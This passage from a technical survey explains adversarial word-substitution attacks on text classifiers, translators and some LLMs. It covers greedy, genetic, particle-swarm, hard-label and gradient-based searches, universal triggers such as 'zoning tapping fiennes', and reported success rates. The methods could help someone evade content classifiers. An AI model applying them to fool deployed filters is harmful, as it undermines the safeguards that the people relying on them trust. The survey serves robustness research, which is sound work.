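Mudryi and Ignatenko then reviewed 100 replacements for each attack on each of three datasets. In the customer reviews, 51% of TextFooler's replacements were acceptable, 40% changed the meaning and 9% were ungrammatical. BERT-Attack's figures were 40%, 54% and 6%. Mudryi and Ignatenko describe BERT-Attack's substitutions as better overall, but their figures across the three datasets support this only for grammar.

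The endings of surrounding words probably help a masked model choose replacements that fit grammatically. In a review of a "very nice cookie", BERT-Attack changed "cookie" to "milk". Both nouns are neuter in Ukrainian, so the adjectives still agreed and the sentence stayed grammatical, but it described a different product. The dictionary method instead chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word in a headline about Formula 1 teams. It replaced *komanda*, which can mean "team" or "command", with a word that means "command". In a review of scented markers, it changed "everything smells" to "everything will stink", which altered both the tense and the opinion.

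Giving a replacement the correct ending was easier than finding one with the correct meaning, and most of the bad replacements had the right form but the wrong meaning. Mudryi and Ignatenko recommend that future attacks identify a word's sense in its sentence before looking up synonyms, and point to an existing model that does this for Ukrainian.

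## Searching for a successful combination of substitutions

An attack that has candidates for every word must still decide which of them to use together, and there are far too many combinations to test. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, every word can take T + 1 forms, counting the original. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, therefore put the number of altered texts at

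(T + 1)^W − 1

If a text has 20 replaceable words with 10 possible replacements each, an attack can produce 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, altered texts. Testing them all at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years. Even if the attack may change no more than three words, there are 1,159,200 possible texts.

Greedy attacks such as TextFooler need at most a couple of hundred queries for a text of this size, but because they never reconsider a swap, they can miss a combination that works. Suppose a classifier gives these (invented) probabilities that "A slow and clumsy thriller" and its variants are negative:

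| | clumsy | awkward | ungainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **slow** | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| **sluggish** | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| **plodding** | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

A greedy attack that starts with "slow" chooses "sluggish", because 0.70 is lower than 0.78. Its best replacement for "clumsy" is then "ungainly", at 0.58, so the attack fails. "A plodding and ungainly thriller" would have flipped the label, but the program has already discarded "plodding".

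Beam search, the simplest remedy, keeps the best few altered texts at each step instead of only one. With a beam width of two, the program would keep both the "sluggish" and the "plodding" versions and find the successful pair at the next step. Other methods keep dozens of texts and combine parts of them.

### The genetic attack

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* keeps a population of 60 altered texts and improves it over as many as 20 generations. It is a score-based attack and works as follows:

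1. It makes 60 copies of the original and mutates each one, which means changing a single word. The program picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. It takes up to eight neighbours, keeps the four that a language model rates most likely in that place, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. It computes each text's fitness, the probability that the victim model gives to the wrong label. If the fittest text already fools the model, the attack ends.
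3. Otherwise the fittest text survives unchanged, and 59 children replace the rest. Each child has two parents, drawn at random with fitter texts more likely, and takes each of its words from one parent or the other (crossover).
4. It mutates every child and goes back to step 2.

Crossover can combine swaps that a greedy search would never have tried together. If one parent contains "plodding" and the other "ungainly", about a quarter of their children will contain both.

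Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 90% accuracy, using 1,000 IMDB reviews of up to 100 words and allowing changes to at most 20% of the words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. When they applied the mutation step greedily to a single candidate text, the attack succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. This baseline is weak because it picked words at random instead of ranking them by importance, so we can learn little from the result about how genetic search compares with an attack like TextFooler.

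Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, on a scale of 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the paper calls a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

### Particle swarm search

Zang and colleagues adapted a method that imitates flocking birds. Each of 60 altered texts is a "particle". The program records the best version that each particle has reached so far, and the best version in the whole swarm. In every round, particles copy words from these two texts. Each word position has a velocity v, and the probability of copying a word there is 1/(1 + e^−v). The update rule is

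v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

where x is the particle's current word in that position, p is the word in its own best version, and g is the word in the swarm's best version. I equals 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. Taken literally, this makes copying less likely exactly where a particle differs from the best texts, so the signs are probably a misprint.

During the search, the weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so old velocities matter less and less. Particles mostly move towards their own best versions at first and towards the swarm's best later, so the search spreads out before it converges. Random mutations introduce new words, but they become rarer the more a text has changed and stop once half its words are different.

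Zang and colleagues ran three searches on the same candidates. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Candidates | Dataset | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and a language model | IMDB | 62.5% | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Embeddings and a language model | SST-2 | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet | IMDB | 73.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| WordNet | SST-2 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
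| HowNet | IMDB | 80.5% | – | 98.7% |
| HowNet | SST-2 | 74.8% | – | 91.2% |

Particle swarm search performed best in every comparison, but the source of candidate words also mattered. HowNet supplied 11 to 14 replacements per word, compared with three or four from the other sources. Switching from WordNet to HowNet raised success on SST-2 by about ten points for both greedy and particle swarm search. Two cells are blank because the published figures for genetic search with HowNet are identical to those in another row, presumably by mistake.

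### Comparing searches on equal terms

Most papers that introduced a new search also changed the candidates or the constraints, so nobody could tell which change had helped. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) made fair comparison much easier with a software library that splits every attack into four interchangeable parts: a goal that defines success, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. The paper rebuilt 16 published attacks in this form, half of which use greedy search with an importance ranking.

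With this library, Yoo and colleagues ran different search methods on the same candidates and constraints. The table shows their results for BERT with HowNet candidates. "Plain greedy" search tests every replacement at every position before each swap and uses no ranking.

| Search | MR success | MR queries | Yelp success | Yelp queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 48.8% | 49 | 72.3% | 279 |
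| Greedy, TextFooler's ranking | 53.6% | 59 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 73.6% | 205 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Plain greedy | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Particle swarm search still came first, but over nearly all the experiments its success rate was only 1.2% higher than beam search's, and it needed 6.3 times as many queries. Its large lead over "greedy" search in Zang and colleagues' results was partly due to the choice of baseline, a saliency-based method like PWWS. The genetic attack did worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and achieving a higher success rate in only one.

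The extra success requires many more queries on long texts. Plain greedy and beam search retest every position after each swap, so their query counts grow with the square of the text's length, while a ranked attack's query count grows in proportion to the length. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or when queries are limited, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise. Beam search also changed the fewest words (2.4% on Yelp, compared with 5.1% for TextFooler's ranking and 6.1% for particle swarm search).

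The candidates and constraints made a bigger difference than the search method. When Yoo and colleagues used counter-fitted embeddings and required a word similarity of at least 0.9, success on MR ranged only from 17.0% to 21.8% across search methods. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the average word has 0.72 neighbours at that threshold, which leaves almost nothing to search. Picking words and neighbours at random, and keeping any swap that helped, succeeded on 17.3% of the MR reviews with 15 queries, while beam search reached 21.8% with 175.

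Berger and colleagues then removed all the constraints, and the success rate of almost every search method approached 100%. Random picking reached 98.7% with 16 queries, while plain greedy search needed 1,112 queries to reach 100%. They concluded that these benchmarks can't show which search is better, because the benchmarks are too easy without constraints and too strict with them. That is fair for success rates, but random picking changed 37.5% of the words and greedy search only 9.2%, so careful search still has the advantage of changing less of the text.

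The same problem affects newer work. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a score-based genetic attack that picks replacements by how well their embeddings fit the surrounding words. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradients. On MR, the results were:

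| Victim model | Original accuracy | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary | Words changed by BAE | Words changed by GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| WordLSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 20.4% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.7% |

GAversary is clearly the most damaging of the three, but it changes up to almost twice as many words and does not constrain part of speech or similarity, so its advantage may come from looser rules rather than the genetic search. In one review, GAversary turned "the figures from the real-life story" into "the numerals from the real-life story", and in another, "over the screen" into "over per screen". Singh and colleagues suggest using it where exposing weaknesses matters more than realistic text.

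### Learning from earlier queries

Attacks that need thousands of queries per text are hard to use in practice. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that 1,000 queries to Google's commercial text service would cost between 50 cents and a dollar. Most attacks discard the results of failed queries, so Li and Yang trained a simple statistical model on all past queries to predict which words are worth attacking. They also tried synonyms first in the direction of the embedding space that had lowered the target model's confidence most.

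Adding these two changes to TextFooler cut the average number of queries per IMDB review from 1,134 to 404, while BERT's after-attack accuracy stayed at about 13%. With the genetic attack, queries fell from 6,493 to 212, and BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6% instead of 45.7%. For this attack, Li and Yang also shrank the population to about five and allowed about 140 generations, so the improvement isn't due to learning from failures alone. The new version also changed 7.6% of words instead of 4.9%.

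Enhos and colleagues did nearly all the searching in advance. They took 200 frequent words from IMDB reviews, and for each word they attacked 100 reviews that contained it, collecting 100 successful alterations per review. They scored every substitution by how much it lowered the model's confidence, how often it had flipped a label, how much it contributed according to a simpler model fitted to the classifier, and how little it changed the meaning. This gave them two dictionaries of substitutions, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones, which barely overlap. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" helps to make a positive review look negative, but the reverse swap does little to make a negative review look positive.

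To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label flips, then undoes any that were unnecessary. Against BERT, it succeeded on 99.70% of IMDB reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. In the same test, TextFooler needed 107 queries, and particle swarm search needed 104,624 to reach a 100% success rate.

The figure of 27.49 queries per review excludes the queries needed to build the dictionary. Taken literally, the procedure involves two million successful alterations, and so at least two million queries. An attacker would have to attack about 25,000 reviews before saving any queries compared with TextFooler. The method makes more sense if the attacker builds the dictionary on a similar model of their own, where queries are free. In that case the success rate was still 97.73%, with 31 queries per review. These results call for some caution because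 Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary from the full IMDB collection, which may have included reviews they later attacked.

Five English teachers labelled 100 of the altered texts, and on average 95.6 of their labels matched the original sentiment. They rated the texts' similarity to the originals 3.6 out of 5 on average and often called the wording "clunky" or "unnatural".

### When the attacker sees only the label

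All the searches so far rely on small drops in the model's confidence. A hard-label attack has access only to the predicted label, so it starts by swapping random words for synonyms until the label flips, which usually distorts the text badly. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the label is still wrong. This produces an adversarial example with fewer changes, which the attack tries to improve further.

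Methods differ mainly in that last stage. The earliest, HLA, used a genetic search, which needs many queries to maintain its population. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate which direction to move in the embedding space. HQA-Attack predicts a promising direction for each position so that it doesn't have to test every synonym.

In *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, Ni, Gong and Liu (2025) instead draw whole texts at random. Every candidate for a word starts with the same probability. The program samples a batch of texts, scores them, and shifts the probabilities towards the substitutions in the highest-scoring texts. When the model's confidence scores are available, a text's score is its similarity to the original multiplied by a measure of the damage to the model's confidence. When only labels are available, the damage is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise,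 so a batch with no wrong labels doesn't show which substitutions work better. For translation models, the damage depends on how far the output has moved from a correct translation.

### LBA and small query budgets

Guo and colleagues argue that most hard-label attacks are still greedy, because they fix one position and never return to it. Their attack, LBA, can revisit positions, and it decides which texts are worth a query before sending them:

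1. It creates a starting text in the usual way, by random swaps and restorations. From then on it changes only positions that differ from the original.
2. It picks one of those positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it.
3. It computes an acceptance rate for the proposed text, using only its own tools and the results of past queries.
4. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the current text and spends no query. If it accepts, the proposal becomes the current text and LBA queries the victim model.
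5. If the label is wrong, LBA records which positions it had changed, tries to restore more original words, and saves the result if it is the best so far. It then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With x\* for the current text and x′ for the proposal, the acceptance rate is

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x\* | x′)] / [π(x\*) · g(x′ | x\*)])

The function π estimates how good an adversarial example a text would be. It multiplies how often changes at the chosen position have coincided with a flipped label by a quality score. The quality score gives half its weight to changing few words, a quarter to similarity, and the rest to grammar and fluency. The g terms adjust for how similar each text is to the original. LBA accepts the proposal if α exceeds a random number between 0 and a limit β. For example, if the g terms cancel out, β is 1, and π is 0.10 for the current text and 0.06 for the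 proposal, LBA accepts with a probability of 60%. LBA can therefore move to a worse text, even one that no longer fools the model, and reach a better one from there.

Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler normally needs. The budgets include the queries for the starting text. Against BERT, the results were:

| Dataset | Query budget | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by best rival |
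|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.66% | 14.03% | 21.56% |
| MR | 100 | 93.57% | 12.41% | 16.23% |
| MR | 150 | 94.61% | 12.05% | 14.42% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.13% | 8.15% | 17.22% |
| Yelp | 400 | 99.38% | 7.26% | 13.68% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.59% | 6.59% | 11.33% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.31% | 4.21% | 14.14% |
| IMDB | 700 | 88.81% | 3.89% | 9.99% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.28% | 3.68% | 8.77% |

Each row has only one success rate because all the hard-label attacks used the same method to find a starting text, and that step determines whether they succeed. LBA's contribution is that it makes fewer changes, and its lead is largest on long reviews and with small query budgets. On MR with 150 queries, its altered texts were almost exactly as similar to the originals as HQA-Attack's (0.874 for both).

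TextFooler, which had access to the model's scores, succeeded on only 13.69% of the MR reviews with 50 queries. Its importance ranking alone takes about 20 queries per review, and every swap must also pass a similarity check. Hard-label attacks get their high success rates partly by accepting much rougher texts at the start.

Guo and colleagues also used the smallest budgets to attack three language models. They call one of them GPT-4o, but the version they give, "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", is the version name of a mini variant, so its figures should not count as results for the full GPT-4o. They don't explain the "tts", which normally stands for text-to-speech.

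| Victim model | Dataset | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | MR | 89.58% | 14.88% | 21.03% |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | Yelp | 63.11% | 12.94% | 27.86% |
| Vicuna (7B) | MR | 96.61% | 11.37% | 14.77% |
| Vicuna (7B) | Yelp | 74.69% | 9.76% | 22.96% |
| "GPT-4o" (mini variant) | MR | 71.68% | 19.78% | 31.77% |
| "GPT-4o" (mini variant) | Yelp | 50.74% | 22.31% | 31.35% |

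Changing a fifth of the words in a 20-word review can easily change its meaning. To fool LLaMA 2, LBA replaced "notch" with "buttocks" in a restaurant review that praised "top notch" service. Ten volunteers labelled 50 IMDB reviews and 50 MR reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT with the middle budget. They recovered the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR ones. For the rival attacks, they recovered even fewer on MR, between 62.8% and 67.5%, but Guo and colleagues report no figure for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of the confusion the attack caused. Nobody checked the texts that fooled the GPT-4o variant. Those had more changed words than the MR reviews the volunteers saw, so the 71.68% probably includes many reviews whose sentiment was no longer clear to a person either.

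## Using gradients to choose substitutions

Each query in a hard-label attack returns one label. An attacker who can read the victim model's parameters learns much more, because a single gradient estimates the effect of every possible substitution. For a text of 20 tokens and a model with a vocabulary of 30,000, measuring every single-token substitution exactly would take about 600,000 queries. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass. Score-based attacks are practical without gradients only because they try a few dozen candidates per word.

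Attackers can compute a model's gradients whenever its developer publishes the weights. Otherwise they can attack a similar model of their own and hope that the altered texts also fool the target.

### The HotFlip estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived the estimate from the way a model stores its input. Each position in the text is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, containing a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token. Replacing token a with token b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If x_a and x_b are those entries and J is the model's loss on the correct label, the replacement changes the loss by about

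ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

The model's first step turns this list into an embedding, and raising x_b slightly adds a little of b's embedding, e_b, to the position. So ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The same holds for a, which gives

ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The attacker computes the gradient g once per position, then one dot product per candidate. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that scoring a whole vocabulary this way took less computation than one forward pass in every model they considered. They also tried a method close to the 2016 attack by Papernot and co-authors, but the dot product method found good tokens faster.

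### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose a classifier rates "A tedious thriller" negative with probability 0.70, and each of its word embeddings has two numbers. The figures in this example are invented. The embedding of "tedious" is (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.8, −0.4). The embedding of "slow" is (1.5, 0.6), so replacing "tedious" with "slow" changes the embedding by (0.5, −0.4). The estimated rise in the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.56.

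The real loss is rarely a straight line, though. Suppose this one curves downwards, so that the actual rise is the estimate minus 0.4 times the squared length of the jump:

| Candidate | Embedding | Jump from "tedious" | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiresome | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| slow | (1.5, 0.6) | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
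| soporific | (3.0, 0.5) | (2.0, −0.5) | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The estimate ranks "soporific" first by a wide margin, but "soporific" is the least damaging of the three. Only "slow" flips the label. The estimate for "tiresome" is nearly right because its embedding is very close to the original word's.

The fast gradient sign method largely avoids this problem because its steps are tiny, but a word substitution has to cover the whole distance between two embeddings. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a paper on provable defences, therefore bounds the effect of a substitution with a linear term and a quadratic term that accounts for the curvature. Roth and colleagues also point out that the estimate treats the rest of the text as fixed, so it can be wrong when an attack changes several words at once. They think the assumptions usually fail in practice, although the attacks usually succeed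 anyway.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested how accurately gradients estimate the effect of character changes on a German-to-English translator that reads individual characters. In every word of each test sentence, they made the character change with the largest estimated rise in the loss, then compared the total estimated rise for the sentence with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimated and true rises put the sentences in the same order. This is accurate enough to make a shortlist of changes but not to pick the single best one. The figure is for character changes and may not apply to word substitutions.

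### Rescoring and beam search

The usual remedy is to use the estimate only to choose a shortlist. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) takes the 50 tokens with the best estimates, runs each altered text through the model, and keeps the one with the best actual loss. In the example above, a shortlist of two would contain "soporific" and "slow", and two forward passes would show that "slow" is better.

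To change several words, the program has to compute a new gradient after each substitution, because the old one was computed for the previous text. Beam search keeps the best few texts at each step and computes a gradient for each. With a beam of ten texts and five substitutions, it needs at most 50 forward and 50 backward passes, plus any for rescoring. The original HotFlip ranked a series of changes by adding up their estimated effects on the loss. In the translation paper, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou instead added the true loss of the text so far to the estimate for the next change. This worked better, presumably because errors in earlier estimates no longer accumulated.

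HotFlip was very effective against a character-level news classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier move an item about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. HotFlip was far less effective with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a WordCNN trained on SST, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 is drawn. They allowed one or two substitutions, each with the same part of speech and an embedding similarity above 0.8, and found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one, a critic wrote that "Enigma" was "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and replacing "good" with "terrific" made the network misclassify the sentence. Such strict constraints left few substitutions for the gradient to choose from, the same difficulty that Berger and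 colleagues later found with other search methods.

Looser constraints did not fully solve the problem. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) let HotFlip change up to a quarter of the words in SST-2 sentences, using candidates from a masked language model. It fooled BERT on 56% of the sentences, but RoBERTa on only 23% and ALBERT on only 18%. A greedy score-based search with the same kind of candidates fooled each of the three models on 88 to 91%. Scoring each candidate exactly therefore worked much better than estimating its effect linearly, at least in this implementation of HotFlip.

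### Triggers that work on many texts

Since a gradient is cheap, an attacker can average it over many reviews and look for words that damage all of them. Wallace and colleagues used this to find universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen prediction when someone adds them to almost any input. Their search for a three-word trigger worked as follows:

1. Put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews.
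2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label "negative" at each trigger position, and average it over the batch.
3. Use the HotFlip formula to shortlist the 20 words that should lower this loss most at each position.
4. Try the shortlisted words on the batch, keep the best, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

The resulting trigger was "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed in front of positive SST reviews, it cut the accuracy of a bidirectional recurrent network from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", was meant to make negative reviews look positive, and it lowered accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers excluded words that openly express sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. In the positive-to-negative attack, accuracy was 46% with a one-word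 trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

Wallace and colleagues also found that rescoring more candidates per position greatly improved the triggers, but a wider beam made little or no difference for classification.

Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the victim model. But it adds gibberish to the text instead of replacing words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can easily detect such sequences. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that people found more natural, so a filter that only looks for gibberish is not a complete defence.

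Later methods that optimise tokens for language models use the same first-order step. *AutoPrompt* (2020), for example, uses it to search for useful prompts rather than harmful ones. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies it to translation models.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

HotFlip replaces one word with another in a single step and relies on the gradient staying the same between them. GBDA, the attack introduced by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, instead gives every vocabulary token a probability at every position and adjusts those probabilities in many small steps.

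The probabilities come from a table of scores Θ with one row per position and one column per token. A softmax over each row turns the scores into probabilities. At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15 and the others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 15 gives the original a probability of about 99%, so the first samples nearly match the original text.

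Drawing a token at random is an all-or-nothing choice, and no gradient passes through it. GBDA therefore uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise g_j (from the Gumbel distribution) to the score of each token j and computes

π_j = exp((Θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens v in the vocabulary. The result is a set of weights that add up to 1. If the temperature T is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, much as in a real draw. If T is higher, the weight is more spread out. The victim model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, a weight of 0.9 on "tedious" and 0.1 on "slow" gives (1.05, 0.96), a point between the two words. Small changes in the scores now cause small changes in the loss, so ordinary gradient descent works.

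GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

average attack loss + λ_lm · (improbability of the text) + λ_sim · (1 − similarity)

The attack loss reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. The second term penalises wording to which a language model assigns low probability. The third measures similarity with BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text, taking context into account. The weights λ set how much fluency and similarity matter. Because these terms are penalties rather than firm limits, a text can still score badly on either if it fools the model well enough.

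After 100 steps, the program draws real tokens from the final probabilities, which turns the mixtures back into text. It draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that fools the model. On 1,000 reviews from each dataset, the accuracy of three models fell as follows (XLM is a multilingual model):

| Victim model | Yelp before | Yelp after | IMDB before | IMDB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.3% | 4.7% | 93.0% | 3.0% |
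| GPT-2 | 97.8% | 2.9% | 93.8% | 7.6% |
| XLM | 96.3% | 3.4% | 87.6% | 0.1% |

On IMDB, this was a bigger drop for BERT than TextFooler or BERT-Attack had caused. GBDA's altered reviews also had high similarity scores, between 0.92 and 0.98.

The distribution is useful even without access to the target model's gradients, because it can supply any number of different texts to try. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2, then sent samples to BERT until one worked, reading only the label. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.5% on IMDB after 116 queries per review, about a tenth as many as TextFooler had needed, and to 2.6% on Yelp after 43. Those counts exclude the computation on GPT-2, which the researchers had also trained for the same task. They allowed up to 1,000 samples per review, so the attack succeeded partly through repeated guessing. Hou and colleagues found that success rates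 usually fell a lot when they tested texts altered to fool one model on another.

The fluency penalty keeps the text readable but, as with CLARE, does not ensure that it stays accurate. Without the penalty, GBDA turned "The European Commission" in a news item into "Thecom Commission". When the penalty was applied, GBDA replaced Turkey with Barcelona to produce "accession talks with Barcelona", and the classifier's label changed from world news to business. BERTScore did not prevent this substitution, even though only countries can join the European Union.

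A smaller problem is that the tokens GBDA chooses may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer would split that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the published accuracies already account for it.

### Cost and fluency compared with score-based attacks

GBDA needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. For a 200-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is six million scores. It also needs a language model with exactly the same tokens as the victim model. Hou and colleagues could test it only on BERT because the published program had no matching language model for RoBERTa or ALBERT.

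Their own attack, TextGrad, is a cheaper variation. It considers only a shortlist of candidates for each position and learns two sets of probabilities, one for which positions to change and one for which candidate to use. At each step it samples 20 versions of the text, averages their gradients, and updates both sets. At the end it samples 20 more and returns the successful text that GPT-2 finds most probable. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, with changes to at most a quarter of the words for every attack except GBDA, which has no firm limit:

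| Attack | What it reads | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE (replacement only) | Scores | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |

Hou and colleagues achieved their highest success rate with TextGrad, which uses gradients, but this was partly due to a good candidate set. The greedy search with the same kind of candidates reached 87.8%, so TextGrad's optimisation added about six points. TextGrad's advantage was larger when the attacks could change only 5% of the words. It succeeded on 31.6% of texts, compared with 20.1% for BAE, the next best attack.

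TextGrad's lead over BAE in fluency is smaller than it looks. BAE came within 21 points of TextGrad's perplexity in about a third of the time. The comparison also favours TextGrad, because TextGrad picks its final text by GPT-2 perplexity and Hou and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger model of the same family.

GBDA took nearly seven times as long as BERT-Attack in this test, although Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues had said that both took about 20 seconds per text. Text length probably explains much of the discrepancy between the results, since BERT-Attack has far fewer words to query in an SST-2 sentence than in a full review.

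Gradients can also save queries in an otherwise ordinary attack. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) kept most of TextFooler's procedure but ranked the words of a tweet by their gradients, which takes two passes per tweet instead of one query per word. They attacked tweets that a fine-tuned BERT had labelled negative and succeeded on 64.86% of them, replacing two words on average. They counted any tweet for which BERT's confidence in "negative" fell below 50% as a success, even if the label stayed the same. The replacements were no more natural than TextFooler's (in one tweet, "pretty bad quality" became "awesomely iffy quality"), because the gradients only identified which words to attack and a thesaurus supplied the replacements.

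## Attacks that lower translation quality

A changed output does not prove that an attack on a translation model has worked, because changing the source's meaning should change the translation. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang et al., 2019) gives an example from an earlier attack, which changed a sentence about two men playing on a street corner into one about two men playing frisbee in a park. The German output changed a great deal, but only because the model had translated both sentences correctly.

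A translation can also be wrong because it stays the same when the meaning of the input changes, which Jia and Liang called overstability. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that someone reported to Google in October 2020. Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence, saying that Biden had won, for both "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". Translation errors can do real harm, and Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a Facebook mistranslation that led to a wrongful arrest in 2017.

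### Weighing damage to the source against damage to the translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Write x for the source and x′ for the altered source, t and t′ for the model's translations of them, and y for a reference, a translation of x by a person. Let s be a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two texts are. The relative drop in translation quality is

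d = [s(y, t) − s(y, t′)] / s(y, t)

If t′ matches the reference at least as well as t does, d is 0. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

An attack succeeds when s(x, x′) + d > 1, which means the translation loses a larger share of its quality than the source loses of its meaning. Suppose the similarity between the two sources is 0.85 and the match with the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Then d is 0.25, the sum is 1.10, and the attack succeeds. If a rougher edit with a similarity of 0.70 caused the same fall, the sum would be 0.95 and the attack would fail.

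Michel and colleagues use the relative drop in translation quality so that results are comparable between languages. French is easier to translate into English than Czech is, so French scores start higher and can drop by more points. Michel and colleagues also recommend reporting both how much meaning the source keeps and how much quality the translation loses, because the sum alone can hide a bad attack. An edit that destroyed half the source's meaning would still count as successful if the translation lost slightly more than half its quality.

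### BLEU, chrF and COMET

The criterion is only as good as the similarity score. The oldest of the common measures, BLEU, counts how many word sequences in a translation also occur in the reference. If p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on, then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. BLEU needs exact matches, so if the reference has "film", it marks down "movie" as much as "spoon".

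A related measure, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words. If P is the share of the translation's character sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, the usual version is

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

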